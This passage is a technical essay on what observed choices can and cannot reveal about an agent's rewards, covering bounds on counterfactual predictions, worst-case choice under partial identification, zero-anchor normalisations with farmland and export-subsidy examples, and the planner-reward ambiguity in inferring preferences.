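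Kalouptsidi and colleagues recommend adding restrictions in steps and reporting the interval after each one, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on each assumption. They illustrate this with a simulated firm that earns 2 a period when demand is low and 4 when it is high, before a fixed cost of 0.5. The firm pays 5 to enter and receives 4.5 when it leaves. Demand stays the same each period with probability 0.75, and the discount factor is 0.9. The government refunds 20% of the entry cost. The researcher knows the earnings before fixed costs and assumes that staying out earns nothing.

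The table shows the long-run effects of the refund. The first set of restrictions requires only that fixed and entry costs are not negative. The next requires that profits are at least as high when demand is high as when it is low, and that the entry cost is at least the first period's profit and at most the expected value of staying in the market forever. The last requires the scrap value to be the same at both levels of demand.

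| Long-run change | True value | Costs not negative | Plus limits on profits and entry costs | Plus constant scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being in the market | −0.0638 | −0.1235 to 0 | −0.1235 to −0.0341 | −0.1235 to −0.0421 |
| Consumer surplus | −0.0875 | −0.1735 to 0 | −0.1735 to −0.0474 | −0.1735 to −0.0573 |
| Value of the firm | 0.9513 | 0 to 1.8229 | 0.4489 to 1.8229 | 0.6388 to 1.8229 |

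As in the earlier example, the refund reduces the time the firm spends in the market. The weakest restrictions rule out an increase but allow no effect, because the entry cost could be zero. The limits on profits and entry costs rule out zero and determine the sign of all three effects.

The size of the effect remains uncertain by a factor of about three. The largest effects come from a reward with no fixed cost, a scrap value of 9.5 and an entry cost of 10, which makes the refund twice its true size. Requiring a constant scrap value doesn't exclude this reward, because its scrap value is already constant.

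The restrictions can also show that an anchor is false. Behaviour fixes the difference between the entry cost and the scrap value at 0.5, so setting the scrap value to zero gives an entry cost of 0.5. The recovered profits are then 1.05 when demand is low and 3.05 when it is high, so a new entrant recoups its entry cost in the first period. That contradicts the second set of restrictions, and anyone who accepts those restrictions must reject a scrap value of zero.

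### Confidence sets for the outcome

These intervals are calculated as if the researcher knew the choice and transition probabilities exactly. When the researcher estimates them, the ends of the interval are uncertain too. Kalouptsidi and colleagues account for this uncertainty by testing candidate values of the outcome one at a time.

Suppose the candidate is a fall of 0.05 in the probability of being in the market. Among the rewards that satisfy the restrictions and lead to that fall, they find the one that best fits the observed behaviour. If 0.05 is in the true interval, at least one of these rewards would perfectly fit data without sampling error, so any mismatch is due to sampling. They keep the candidate if the mismatch is no larger than sampling would plausibly produce.

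Kalouptsidi and colleagues repeat the calculation on many small subsamples to estimate how large a mismatch sampling produces. With N agents, they recommend subsamples of about N^(2/3) agents. The simplest bootstrap, which draws new samples as large as the original, isn't valid here, partly because the inequalities create kinks, where a small change in the data can make a restriction start or stop mattering. They prove that, under weak conditions, a 90% confidence set built by subsampling contains the true outcome at least about 90% of the time in large enough samples. The same sample size is large enough for every set of true probabilities that the conditions allow.

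Testing each candidate directly would take too long. The method instead allows a certain amount of mismatch, finds the lowest and highest outcomes consistent with it, and repeats this for a range of amounts. With 50 amounts, two bounds and 1,000 subsamples, one confidence interval still requires solving about 100,000 optimisation problems.

### Export subsidies for Colombian knitting mills

In 2007, Das, Roberts and Tybout compared three ways for a government to encourage exports. It could pay firms a percentage of their export revenue, part of the fixed cost of exporting each year, or part of the cost of starting to export. They concluded that revenue subsidies increase export revenue the most per peso spent and entry subsidies the least. To reach this result, they set the scrap value to zero and assumed that entry and fixed costs don't vary with the exchange rate or export demand.

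Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined the ranking with the same data on 64 knitting mills from 1981 to 1991. They considered a 2% revenue subsidy, a 28% fixed-cost subsidy and a 25% entry subsidy, and applied the same sequence of restrictions as in their simulated example. The table shows the extra export revenue per peso of subsidy, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Subsidy | Costs not negative | Plus limits on profits and entry costs | Plus constant scrap value |
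|---|---|---|---|
| Export revenue | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) |
| Fixed cost | 11.63 to 17.12 (10.96 to 19.14) | 11.73 to 13.34 (10.97 to 14.66) | 11.92 to 12.61 (11.01 to 13.67) |
| Entry cost | 6.06 to 13.19 (4.91 to 14.04) | 7.86 to 12.87 (5.73 to 13.98) | 8.88 to 9.36 (4.96 to 13.58) |

The revenue subsidy has a single estimate because the researcher observes export revenue and so knows the payment. Under the weakest restrictions, a fixed-cost subsidy could do better or worse than a revenue subsidy. With the limits on profits and entry costs, revenue subsidies rank first, but ranking the other two subsidies requires a constant scrap value.

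A constant scrap value rules out the possibility that firms with low export revenue recover more when they stop exporting. If they did, an entry subsidy would encourage these firms to start and stop repeatedly, while firms with high revenue would keep exporting for longer. This pattern would make the subsidy more effective.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude from the overlapping intervals in the middle column that the ranking depends on this assumption. But overlap alone doesn't show that entry subsidies rank above fixed-cost subsidies under even one compatible reward, since the ends of the two intervals may come from different rewards. In the earlier example, a 40% refund gives an entry probability between 0.594 and 0.722. This overlaps with the range for a 50% refund, yet the larger refund produces more entry under every reward in the dealer's range. The method can also compute bounds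 on the difference between the two subsidies' effects, which would settle the question.

Sampling error is a bigger problem for the ranking. In the last column, the estimated interval for the entry subsidy is 0.48 wide, but its confidence interval is 8.62 wide and contains nearly all of the fixed-cost subsidy's confidence interval. Data on more firms would now help more than further restrictions.

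The intervals also rely on some of the original study's assumptions. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2024) estimated the scale of the taste shocks with the scrap value set to zero, then held the scale at that estimate while computing the bounds (*Supplement to “Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models”*). The estimate is 26, with a 90% confidence interval from 8 to 48. Allowing for that uncertainty would presumably widen the intervals for the fixed-cost and entry subsidies.

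### Choosing for the worst case

Sometimes a range isn't enough because someone has to act. An engineer has to install one policy in a robot, and a forecaster may have to publish one number. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Let L(r,x) be the loss from choosing x when the true reward is r. The rule selects the x that minimises

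max_r L(r,x)

where the maximum is over the compatible set. The value of this maximum at the chosen x is the largest loss the user could suffer. If it is too large, the user knows that the data are not good enough for the purpose.

The loss depends on how the prediction is used. For a forecast, it can be the absolute error, so the best choice is the midpoint of the interval. For the half refund, the midpoint is an entry probability of 0.69, which is wrong by at most 0.08. A researcher who instead sets the scrap value to zero predicts 0.609, which could be wrong by 0.16.

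A policy's loss can be defined as the gap between its expected return and the best possible return under r. Suppose one compatible reward gives 1 for action A and 0 for action B, while another gives 0.9 for A and 1 for B. The two rewards favour different actions, so a researcher who requires every compatible reward to favour the same action cannot choose. But always taking A loses at most 0.1. Taking A 91% of the time and B otherwise lowers the worst-case loss slightly, to 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli suggest an equal mixture in an example of this kind, but here that would lose 0.5 under the first reward.

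Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, estimates how much better one policy is than another according to an unknown reward. It accepts demonstrations that are within a stated distance of optimal, comparisons between pairs of trajectories, and comparisons between pairs of policies. It proceeds as follows:

1. It estimates from records how often each policy visits each state and takes each action. It also explores the environments in which the demonstrations took place, to learn what the best policy there could achieve.
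2. It finds the smallest difference m and the largest difference M between the two policies' returns, over all rewards that agree with the data. Both problems are convex, so there are no false optima. The algorithm alternates between adjusting the reward and increasing the penalties on any constraints that the reward violates.
3. It reports the midpoint (M + m)/2 and the worst-case error (M − m)/2.

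Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the midpoint's true error exceeds the smallest possible worst-case error by at most ε, and the reported worst-case error is accurate to within ε. With X states, A actions and H periods, the number of recorded trajectories per policy grows at most in proportion to XAH⁵/(ε²ξ²), ignoring logarithmic factors, and exploration can require a further factor of X. The proof assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint by a margin of at least ξ. This rules out treating a demonstration as exactly optimal, because no reward can make a policy better than the best one.

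The algorithm, Rob-ReL, was tried on one small problem. Alice is driving on a three-lane road with balls, squares and triangles on it, which she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The researcher wants to know how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. From six pieces of feedback, Rob-ReL calculated that the difference lies between −0.62 and 1.02, so it reported the midpoint, 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. A reward picked arbitrarily from the set could have had a worst-case error as high as 1.64.

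The experiment illustrates the method well but barely tests it, because Lazzati and Metelli gave the algorithm the exact policies and transition probabilities. It also does not show which policy Alice prefers. More feedback of the same kinds can narrow the interval but can never exclude zero, because the all-zero reward is compatible with all of it. To establish a strict preference, a researcher has to add a constraint that excludes this reward, for example that Alice values a ball at 0.5 or more.

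### A central reward, or an average over rewards

An engineer who doesn't yet know how a reward will be used might choose a central one, whose greatest distance from any member of the compatible set is as small as possible. If the firm's scrap value can be anywhere from 0 to 4, the central reward has a scrap value of 2, an entry cost of 4 and a profit of 1.

The central reward's prediction can differ from the midpoint of the possible predictions. Under the central reward, the half refund is worth 4.08 to a firm outside the market, an estimate that could be wrong by as much as 2.93. The midpoint of the possible gains is 4.39, which could be wrong by at most 2.62. The difference is small here, but it shows why Lazzati and Metelli start from the intended use.

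They also prove that the best reward for a given use may be outside the compatible set. Suppose one compatible reward gives three actions 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. An engineer who uses a reward that favours the third action loses 0.5 under either one, but could lose 1 by using a reward that favours the first or second. Neither compatible reward favours the third action, nor does any average of the two. The best reward for this decision is therefore one the agent can't have, so an engineer who uses it shouldn't present it as the agent's own.

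How much a worst-case choice improves on an arbitrary one depends on the loss. If the loss is a true distance, the choice can at most halve the worst-case loss, as it did for Alice. For planning, the improvement can be much greater. When an expert behaves optimally, the all-zero reward is compatible, and an engineer who optimises it might install any policy. An engineer who instead optimises a reward under which the expert's policy is the only optimal one will copy the expert and lose nothing in the same environment.

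The Bayesian alternative is to assign each reward a probability before seeing the data and minimise the average loss. Ramachandran and Amir proposed this for inverse reinforcement learning in 2007. It is useful when something is known about likely scrap values. If the dealer thinks the equipment is worth nothing with probability 0.8 and worth 4 with probability 0.2, the average entry probability is 0.8 × 0.609 + 0.2 × 0.769 = 0.641.

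But records of the firm's behaviour can never correct the dealer's probabilities. The observed choices are equally likely under every compatible reward, so the relative odds of any two compatible rewards stay the same as in the prior, however long the record grows. The answer can also depend on how the prior expresses ignorance. If all scrap values between 0 and 4 are equally likely, the median is 2, but if all possible ratios of scrap value to entry cost are equally likely, the median scrap value is 1. Someone who averages over rewards should therefore also report the bounds, so that a client can see how much of the answer comes from the prior.

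### Wide intervals, slow computation and caution

Bounds can be too wide to help, as the first column of the Colombian table shows for the choice between revenue and fixed-cost subsidies. A wide interval still gives the client a reason to look for more information. Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing the next piece of feedback by how much it is certain to reduce the worst-case loss, whatever the answer. For example, asking the dealer whether the scrap value is above 2 would roughly halve the range for the half refund either way.

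Lazzati and Metelli warn that narrowing an interval with a stronger assumption reduces the error a researcher can measure but may add error the researcher can't measure. The same caution applies to the constant scrap value in the Colombian study.

The bounds can be hard to compute. Rust's bus model has 90 mileage states, so the solver has to choose 180 rewards and 90 new choice probabilities. Kalouptsidi and colleagues report that standard software handles problems of realistic size when the researcher supplies the derivatives. If the discount factor or shock distribution is unknown, the solver has to search over that as well, the bounds widen, and the researcher has to limit its possible values too. The problem isn't convex in general, so a solver can stop short of the true bound and report an interval that is too narrow, with no sign of the error in the output. Kalouptsidi and colleagues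 guard against this by starting the search from several random points, 25 in the Colombian application.

Whether a worst-case choice is too cautious depends partly on how the loss is defined. Suppose a scheme gains 10 under most compatible rewards and loses 1 under the rest, while doing nothing always gives 0. A government that looks only at the worst outcome does nothing. If it instead measures loss against the best available option, as Lazzati and Metelli do for planning, it adopts the scheme, because doing nothing could fall short by 10 and the scheme by at most 1.

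Even with that definition, if the scheme gains 1 under nearly every reward and loses 2 under a single far-fetched one, the rule still rejects it. The rule gives that reward full weight as long as it stays in the set, so the limits of the set matter a great deal. If the dealer had put the highest scrap value at 6 instead of 4, the midpoint forecast for the half refund would have moved from 0.69 to 0.72, with no change in the firm's behaviour.

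## Whether an anchor is a convention or a claim about the agent

A researcher who sets the firm's scrap value to zero recovers an entry cost of 2, although the firm pays 4. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the researcher meant the zero as a convention or as a claim about the firm. Kang describes the anchor as "a normalization, not a restriction", which fixes the location of the reward without limiting the preferences the model can represent. Kalouptsidi and colleagues regard a zero scrap value as an assumption that researchers can rarely justify, because data on scrap values and costs are scarce. Geng and colleagues also treat the anchor's reward as a fact the researcher must know in advance, although they think zero is often a natural value for doing nothing.

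Kang is right about behaviour in the observed environment. Every softmax policy is compatible with exactly one reward that assigns zero to the anchor action, so no record of choices can show that the zero is wrong.

But the zero does restrict how rewards compare between states. If being out of the market always has a reward of zero, a firm that leaves and sells its equipment gets the same reward as a firm that was never in the market. This is false if the equipment sells for 2.

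Kang's theorem on exact recovery also requires the anchor action's true reward to be zero. If the zero is only a convention, the method recovers the one compatible reward that is zero at the anchor, which may not be the agent's. A researcher who claims to have recovered a firm's own entry cost is therefore also assuming something about its scrap value.

### Gao's test

*When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (Gao, 2026) offers a general way to settle such disputes. Gao calls two versions of a model equivalent if a transformation turns one into the other while preserving the data and every assumption of the model. Equivalent versions form a class, and a normalisation picks exactly one member of each class. A quantity is normalisation-free if it has the same value for every member of a class.

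Gao proves that a quantity that varies within a class can't be point identified for every possible truth, and that a genuine normalisation doesn't change the range of possible answers to any fixed question.

For a softmax agent with a known discount factor and known transition probabilities, each class is a compatible set, made up of one reward and all its shaped versions. Setting the anchor to zero picks one member of each set, so it meets Gao's definition. The zero therefore provides no information about the firm's entry cost. The recovered value of 2 is what the entry cost would be if the scrap value were zero.

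The recovered numbers still describe the firm if we label them correctly. As long as staying out earns nothing, the recovered entry cost of 2 is the true entry cost minus the scrap value, or the part the firm never gets back. The recovered profit of 0.8 is the true profit of 1 minus the 0.2 in interest that the firm gives up by keeping equipment it could sell for 2.

Gao's test shows where the two sides agree. The anchor is a convention for any question to which all the compatible rewards give the same answer, such as the effect of a flat grant to entrants. For every other question, such as the effect of a percentage refund, the anchor is an assumption, because a different anchor would give a different answer. Gao calls the usual normalisation of the outside option in dynamic discrete choice "famously not free".

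He warns particularly about percentages. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin, because each scale has its own zero. Percentage changes in the firm's value also depend on where zero is set. A grant of 2 to each entrant benefits a firm already in the market, because the firm can now leave and return more cheaply. The gain is 2.59 under both the true reward and the anchored one, but it is 23% of the firm's value under the true reward and 28% under the anchored one.

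Whether a zero counts as a normalisation also depends on what else the researcher has assumed. Gao takes an example from work by Agostinelli and Wiswall and by Freyberger on how children's skills develop. Skill has no natural unit, so researchers often set its scale separately in each period. This is harmless if the model lets skills develop in any way. But some standard formulas already determine how the scale in one period relates to the scale in the next, so setting it again adds a restriction that may be false.

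The firm's case is similar if the researcher also takes the firm's profit of 1 from its accounts. With the payoff from staying out set to zero, only one compatible reward has that profit, and it has a scrap value of 2. Setting the scrap value to zero would then contradict the data, so it no longer selects one of the compatible rewards.

Researchers face the same issue if they use some other restriction instead of an anchor. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that any set of restrictions that leaves one compatible reward is equivalent to stating the reference action's reward in every state. In their simulation of entry and exit, for example, setting the fixed cost to zero amounted to claiming that the scrap value was 120.

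### The error from a false anchor

Suppose the anchor truly pays g(s), but the researcher sets it to zero. The recovered reward r̂ produces the same behaviour as the true reward r, so it must be a shaped version of it:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,a]

For the anchor action, r̂ is zero and r is g(s), which gives

0 = g(s) + Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s')|s,anchor]

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the anchor action, and write g and Φ as lists with one entry per state. The equation becomes 0 = g + (I − βP)Φ, so

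Φ = −(I − βP)⁻¹g

The term (I − βP)⁻¹g is the discounted total that the agent would collect by taking the anchor action forever. The potential Φ subtracts this total from the value of each state. If the researcher sets the anchor to a wrong nonzero value, the same formula applies with g replaced by the error in that value.

For the firm, the anchor is being out of the market, with g(Out) = 0 and g(In) = 2. A firm that takes the anchor forever from inside the market collects the scrap value once and nothing afterwards. So Φ(Out) = 0 and Φ(In) = −2. The recovered rewards are then:

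- Entering: −3 + 0 − 0.9 × (−2) = −1.2
- Staying in: 1 − 2 − 0.9 × (−2) = 0.8
- Exiting: 2 − 2 − 0.9 × 0 = 0

These are the values that the anchor theorem gave when the researcher wrongly set the scrap value to zero.

If g is the same number k in every state, Φ is −k/(1−β) everywhere and each recovered reward is too low by k. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the agent's choices, even after the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. The firm's recovered entry cost is still correct, because it is the difference between two rewards that are wrong by the same amount. But the recovered profit is wrong by k, so the researcher would misjudge the effect of a 10% tax on profits.

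If g varies between states, the error differs between rewards and can change the predicted behaviour. So a researcher defending the assumption that doing nothing has zero reward should worry more about whether that reward is the same in every state than about whether it is exactly zero.

In the supplement to their paper, Geng and colleagues tested Deep PQR with a deliberately false anchor. The size of the resulting error depends on how the anchor's true reward varies between states, so we can't infer from a test with one false anchor how large the error would be for real airlines.

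### Scrap values that move with the market

Kalouptsidi's 2014 study of ship prices shows that g can vary a great deal. Scrap values in shipping change dramatically with market conditions, so it isn't safe to assume that they are zero or constant.

Suppose, for example, that the firm's scrap value is 4 when demand is high and 1 when it is low, and that demand stays the same from one period to the next with probability 0.75. Setting the scrap value to zero makes Φ −4 for a firm in the market when demand is high and −1 when it is low. The error in the recovered profit is today's Φ minus 0.9 times the expected value of tomorrow's Φ.

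| Demand | Scrap value now | Expected scrap value next period | Error in recovered profit | Amount by which the recovered entry reward is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3.25 | −1.075 | 2.925 |
| Low | 1 | 1.75 | +0.575 | 1.575 |

A firm that keeps operating when demand is high passes up a good price for its equipment and can expect a worse one later. The anchored reward includes no scrap value, so this loss appears as lower profit. When demand is low, the firm gains by waiting to sell, and this gain appears as higher profit.

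The recovered gap between profits at high and low demand is therefore too small by 1.65. If the true gap were 1.65, the researcher would conclude that demand has no effect on profit. A constant scrap value of 2.5 would lower both recovered profits by 0.25 and leave the gap correct.

### Farmland prices and a fertiliser tax

The most direct test of a zero anchor comes from American farmland. Scott (2013) modelled field owners, who decide each year whether to plant crops or leave the land for other uses, such as pasture or hay. The reward for each choice has one part that depends on current returns and another that depends on how many years the field has been out of crops. To estimate the model, Scott set the second part to zero for owners who don't plant, whatever the number of years.

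Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated this model twice, using land-use records for 515 counties from 2010 to 2013 and for 132 counties from 2008. They first imposed Scott's zeros, then dropped them and used farmland resale prices to measure V, the value of owning a field in each state. No anchor is necessary once V is available, because V, the policy and the transition probabilities together determine the reward.

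The table gives their average estimates of the second part of the reward, in dollars per acre.

| Decision | Years since last crop | With Scott's zeros | With resale prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 0 | −722 | −1,229 |
| Plant | 1 | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Plant | 2 or more | −5,071 | −4,530 |
| Don't plant | 0 | 0 | −2,380 |
| Don't plant | 1 | 0 | 470 |
| Don't plant | 2 or more | 0 | −455 |

A joint test rejects the hypothesis that all three rewards for not planting are zero. Setting them to zero also produces the odd estimate that planting costs $2,584 an acre after a year's rest but only $722 straight after a crop, even though rest helps the soil recover. When resale prices are used instead, the estimated cost is slightly lower after a year's rest. That difference is small compared with the margins of error, so the evidence against the zeros is stronger than the evidence for any particular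 benefit from resting the land.

We can also check the formula for anchor error against these estimates. Let g be the resale-price estimates for not planting, which are −2,380, 470 and −455 for fields that have been out of crops for zero, one, and two or more years. A field left out of crops moves through these states in order and stays in the last. With a discount factor of 0.95, the formula gives potentials of 10,139, 8,167 and 9,092. The predicted errors in the three planting rewards are +507, −1,465 and −540, which match the differences between the two columns to within a dollar. The anchor therefore accounts for all of the difference between the two sets of estimates. Most of the potential comes from the −455 estimate, the smallest in magnitude that clearly differs from zero, because a loss of $455 an acre every year has a discounted total of about $9,092.

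Rejecting the zeros relies on resale prices being a good measure of V. Kalouptsidi and colleagues assume there are many similar owners, so that competition drives a field's price to its value. They also checked that the fields sold resemble other fields and found no sign that land use changes when a field is sold.

If prices were too high by the same amount in every state, all the estimated rewards would be too high by the same amount. A uniform error can't explain the result, because the estimates for not planting differ. The 95% confidence interval is −4,050 to −1,900 for a field that has just had a crop and −777 to 829 after a year without one. Prices could still bias the estimates if the error varied with a field's recent use, for instance if buyers paid extra for land already cleared for crops because they wanted to build on it.

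Kalouptsidi and colleagues then used both versions of the estimates to predict the effects of two changes. The first is a permanent 10% increase in crop returns. Both versions give a long-run elasticity of 0.57, so cropland would grow by roughly 5.7%. They have to agree because behaviour determines how strongly owners respond to returns, and both versions use the same estimate of that response. Their agreement is therefore not evidence for Scott's zeros.

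The second change resembles a fertiliser tax. Resting land for a year saves fertiliser, but the saving is hard to measure directly, so Kalouptsidi and colleagues inferred it from the estimated planting rewards. They describe the tax as raising the cost of replanting by 10% of the benefit of a year's rest. The average estimates with resale prices put the benefit at $110 an acre, which makes the tax $11. With Scott's zeros, the supposed benefit is −$1,862, so the tax becomes a payment of $186 to owners who replant.

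With the zeros, the model predicts that the tax increases cropland by 32%. With resale prices, it predicts a decrease, which the study lists as −0.16, or 16% if read the same way. The direction is more certain than the size, because the study's text gives the increase as 32% while its table labels 0.32 a percentage change. The printed formula for the tax also has the opposite sign to the one described in the text, but the reported results match the text.

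The choice of anchor matters here because it changes the size and sign of the tax. If the government set a tax of $11 an acre on replanting, both versions would predict the same response, because the payment would be known. Someone who could measure the fertiliser saved by resting a field wouldn't have to choose between the two sets of estimates.

### How to defend or check an anchor

Accounting data can show that an anchor is false, as the firm's recorded profit of 1 did. But the recovered profit of 0.8 falls short of the true profit by only 10% of the missing scrap value. Inferring the scrap value from the accounts therefore multiplies any error in the recorded profit by ten, so an error of 0.05 in profit becomes an error of 0.5 in scrap value.

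How the accountants define profit matters too. If they charged the firm 10% a year for the capital tied up in its equipment, valued at its resale price, the accounts would show a profit of 0.8, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the zero scrap value is correct.

Asset prices are more informative when they are available. An investor outside the market would pay up to V(In) − V(Out) to take over an operating firm. That maximum is 3.48 under the true reward and 1.48 under the anchored one, a difference equal to the scrap value of 2. An error of 0.05 in the price makes the inferred scrap value wrong by only 0.05. The researcher still has to convert the price into the units of the reward and argue, as in the farmland study, that buyers pay what the asset is worth to its owner.

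A researcher who knows the reward of a second action, even in one state, can also check the first anchor by comparing that reward with the one recovered from it. The comparison should be made state by state where possible, because averaging can hide errors. In the example with scrap values of 4 and 1, the recovered profits are wrong by 1.075 and 0.575 in opposite directions. High and low demand are equally common in the long run, so the average profit is wrong by only 0.25.

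The check also needs information the researcher hasn't already used. If the researcher sets the weight on entropy so that the model matches a firm's average profit, as Geng and colleagues suggest, that match can't also be evidence for the anchor.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the anchor by restricting how payoffs vary, as Hao and colleagues do. Without such a restriction or outside evidence, they can report how the results change with g. Gao recommends stating which versions of the model are equivalent and how each result depends on the version chosen. In earlier work on how networks form, he left the normalising constants free and presented his results for the whole class. For the firm, this means reporting the entry cost and profit for each possible scrap value, instead of a single entry cost of 2.

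The same can be done for predictions. Suppose a reform gives the firm the second market's entry cost of 3 from the earlier example.

| Scrap value | Entry cost now | Change in entry cost | Entry probability after the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +1 | 0.466 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.534 |
| 2 | 4 | −1 | 0.609 |
| 3 | 5 | −2 | 0.690 |
| 4 | 6 | −3 | 0.769 |

Setting the scrap value to zero led to the prediction that entry falls from 0.534, but the table shows that entry falls only if the equipment sells for less than 1.

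A researcher cannot vary the anchor's reward, g, separately in each of hundreds of states. The error formula suggests first varying how g differs between states, for example by trying different rates at which the scrap value rises with demand, because raising g by the same amount everywhere changes few predictions.

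## What can be said about what the agent values

A researcher may want to know what an agent values, such as how much a firm gains from being in a market or what a language model has learned to pursue. Under the softmax rule, behaviour determines how the agent ranks whole policies in the environment where the researcher observed it, but not the reward for a single step. The inferred ranking may also be wrong if the agent doesn't follow the softmax rule.

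### The agent's ranking of whole policies

Let ρ be any policy, whether or not the agent follows it, and let J(ρ) be its expected discounted total of rewards from a starting state s₀. Shaping adds the following amount to the discounted total in period t, counting from zero:

β^t E[Φ(s_t)] − β^(t+1) E[Φ(s_(t+1))]

When we add up these amounts over the first T periods, the second term of each period cancels the first term of the next. This leaves Φ(s₀) − β^T E[Φ(s_T)]. With finitely many states and β below 1, the last term shrinks to zero as T grows, so the new total is

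J̃(ρ) = J(ρ) + Φ(s₀)

All compatible rewards are shaped versions of one another, and shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy from a given start. Compatible rewards therefore give the same difference in value between any two policies from that start, measured in units of the taste shocks. This still holds when the entropy bonus is included, because the bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward.

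For example, suppose the firm starts outside the market, operates for n periods and then leaves for good. Under every compatible reward, this is worth 6 − 8 × 0.9^n more than never entering. The difference is −1.2 for one period, −0.48 for two and 0.17 for three. The firm's behaviour is therefore enough to establish that entry is worthwhile only if the firm stays for at least three periods.

The rewards for single steps are less certain. If staying out earns nothing and the scrap value is s, the entry cost is 2 + s and the operating profit is 0.8 + 0.1s, so the immediate reward for entering is −1.2 − 0.9s. With the true scrap value of 2, this reward is −3, and the firm takes a loss on entry in return for later profits. If the firm instead had to pay 2 to clean up its site when it left, the reward would be 0.6, and entering would be profitable immediately. The researcher can't tell which of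 these cases describes the firm.

The researcher also cannot tell whether the firm would rather start inside or outside the market. The value of starting inside minus the value of starting outside is 1.48 + s, which is 3.48 with the true scrap value (s = 2) and −0.52 with the clean-up cost (s = −2). The proof does not cover this comparison because it compares policies only from the same starting state.

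When outcomes are uncertain, behaviour determines a policy's average total but not how good each outcome is. In the market where half of entrants fail, an entrant that succeeds and sells up at once gets 0.9s more than one that fails. A researcher who sees only that market knows that the two totals average −2.1, but not how much worse failure is.

The kind of policy comparison that Lazzati and Metelli study has a worst-case error of zero for a softmax agent in its own environment, no matter how uncertain the reward is.

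### Reward levels and comparisons between agents

Adding 1 to each of the firm's rewards adds 10 to the value of every policy but doesn't change the firm's choices. The claim that the firm is worth 7.63 when outside the market therefore depends on setting the reward for staying out to zero. Similarly, a mouse's route through a maze can show which parts it prefers, but not whether being in the maze is good or bad for it.

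Percentage changes in welfare also depend on the chosen zero, but Gao finds that changes measured in money sometimes don't. In the standard logit model with a constant value of money, the choice of zero cancels when the researcher subtracts welfare before a policy from welfare after it. The scale cancels too, because the researcher divides the difference by the effect of price on choice, which is measured on the same scale. For the firm, the grant of 2 was worth 4.08 under every compatible reward, or $40,800 if one unit of reward is $10,000.

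Comparing what two agents value requires a common zero and a common unit. Suppose one firm has equipment worth 2 and another faces a clean-up cost of 2, but they enter and leave the market at the same rates. While in the market, the first firm is worth 11.12 and the second is worth 7.12, but an observer cannot infer this difference from their choices.

Suppose a third firm earns the same dollar amounts as the first, but its taste shocks are twice as large. It enters with probability 0.487 and stays with probability 0.721. A researcher who assumes that every firm's shocks are the same size will estimate the third firm's rewards to be half as large as the first's, and may conclude that it cares half as much about profit. Observing how each firm responds to a known payment would let the researcher put the rewards in a common unit, but would not identify their zero point.

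### Splitting behaviour into a reward and a decision procedure

So far we have assumed that the agent follows the softmax rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how the agent makes decisions. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, a procedure that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the observed policy if applying the planner to the reward gives that policy.

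If the planner is unrestricted, every reward is compatible with every policy, because we can choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. The table shows five planner-reward pairs that explain why the optimal firm is always in the market.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| The true rewards | Maximise the discounted total |
| Zero for everything | Always be in the market, whatever the reward |
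| 1 for being in, 0 for being out | Maximise this period's reward |
| −1 for being in, 0 for being out | Minimise this period's reward |
| The true rewards with their signs reversed | Minimise the discounted total |

Observing the firm in more environments may not narrow down its reward. If it stays out of a second market, the habit in the second row becomes "be in the first market and out of the second", and the reward can still be zero. A second environment can remove the ambiguity due to shaping, though, if the agent follows the softmax rule in both.

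Someone who wants to help the agent could fail badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017) about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy. Whatever policy the helper follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward.

Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the second, third and fourth rows need only a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the signs of the reward and the planner also takes only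 a few lines, so the reversed pair is about as complex as the original.

These results hold for any programming language in which the extra steps are short. Measuring running time as well as length doesn't make simplicity sufficient to identify the reward, because a planner that ignores the reward runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward's complexity doesn't help either, since the second row has the simplest possible reward.

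Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than these false ones. A reasonable account has to state how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. A description of behaviour therefore seems to lack information needed to judge whether that behaviour is rational.

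This conjecture is less convincing than the theorems. It concerns how people judge rationality, but a person's brain might contain a fairly compact reward and planner, and the shortest program for the person's behaviour might work by running that pair. The true pair would then be about as simple as the false ones, so simplicity would not favour a false pair.

### Ways to choose between the pairs

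Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning what people want. They note that people routinely judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. If researchers could state a small number of these, they might be able to infer the rest from data. The softmax rule is one such assumption, but it works poorly for people who repeat the same mistake, because it treats a frequent choice as evidence of a high value.

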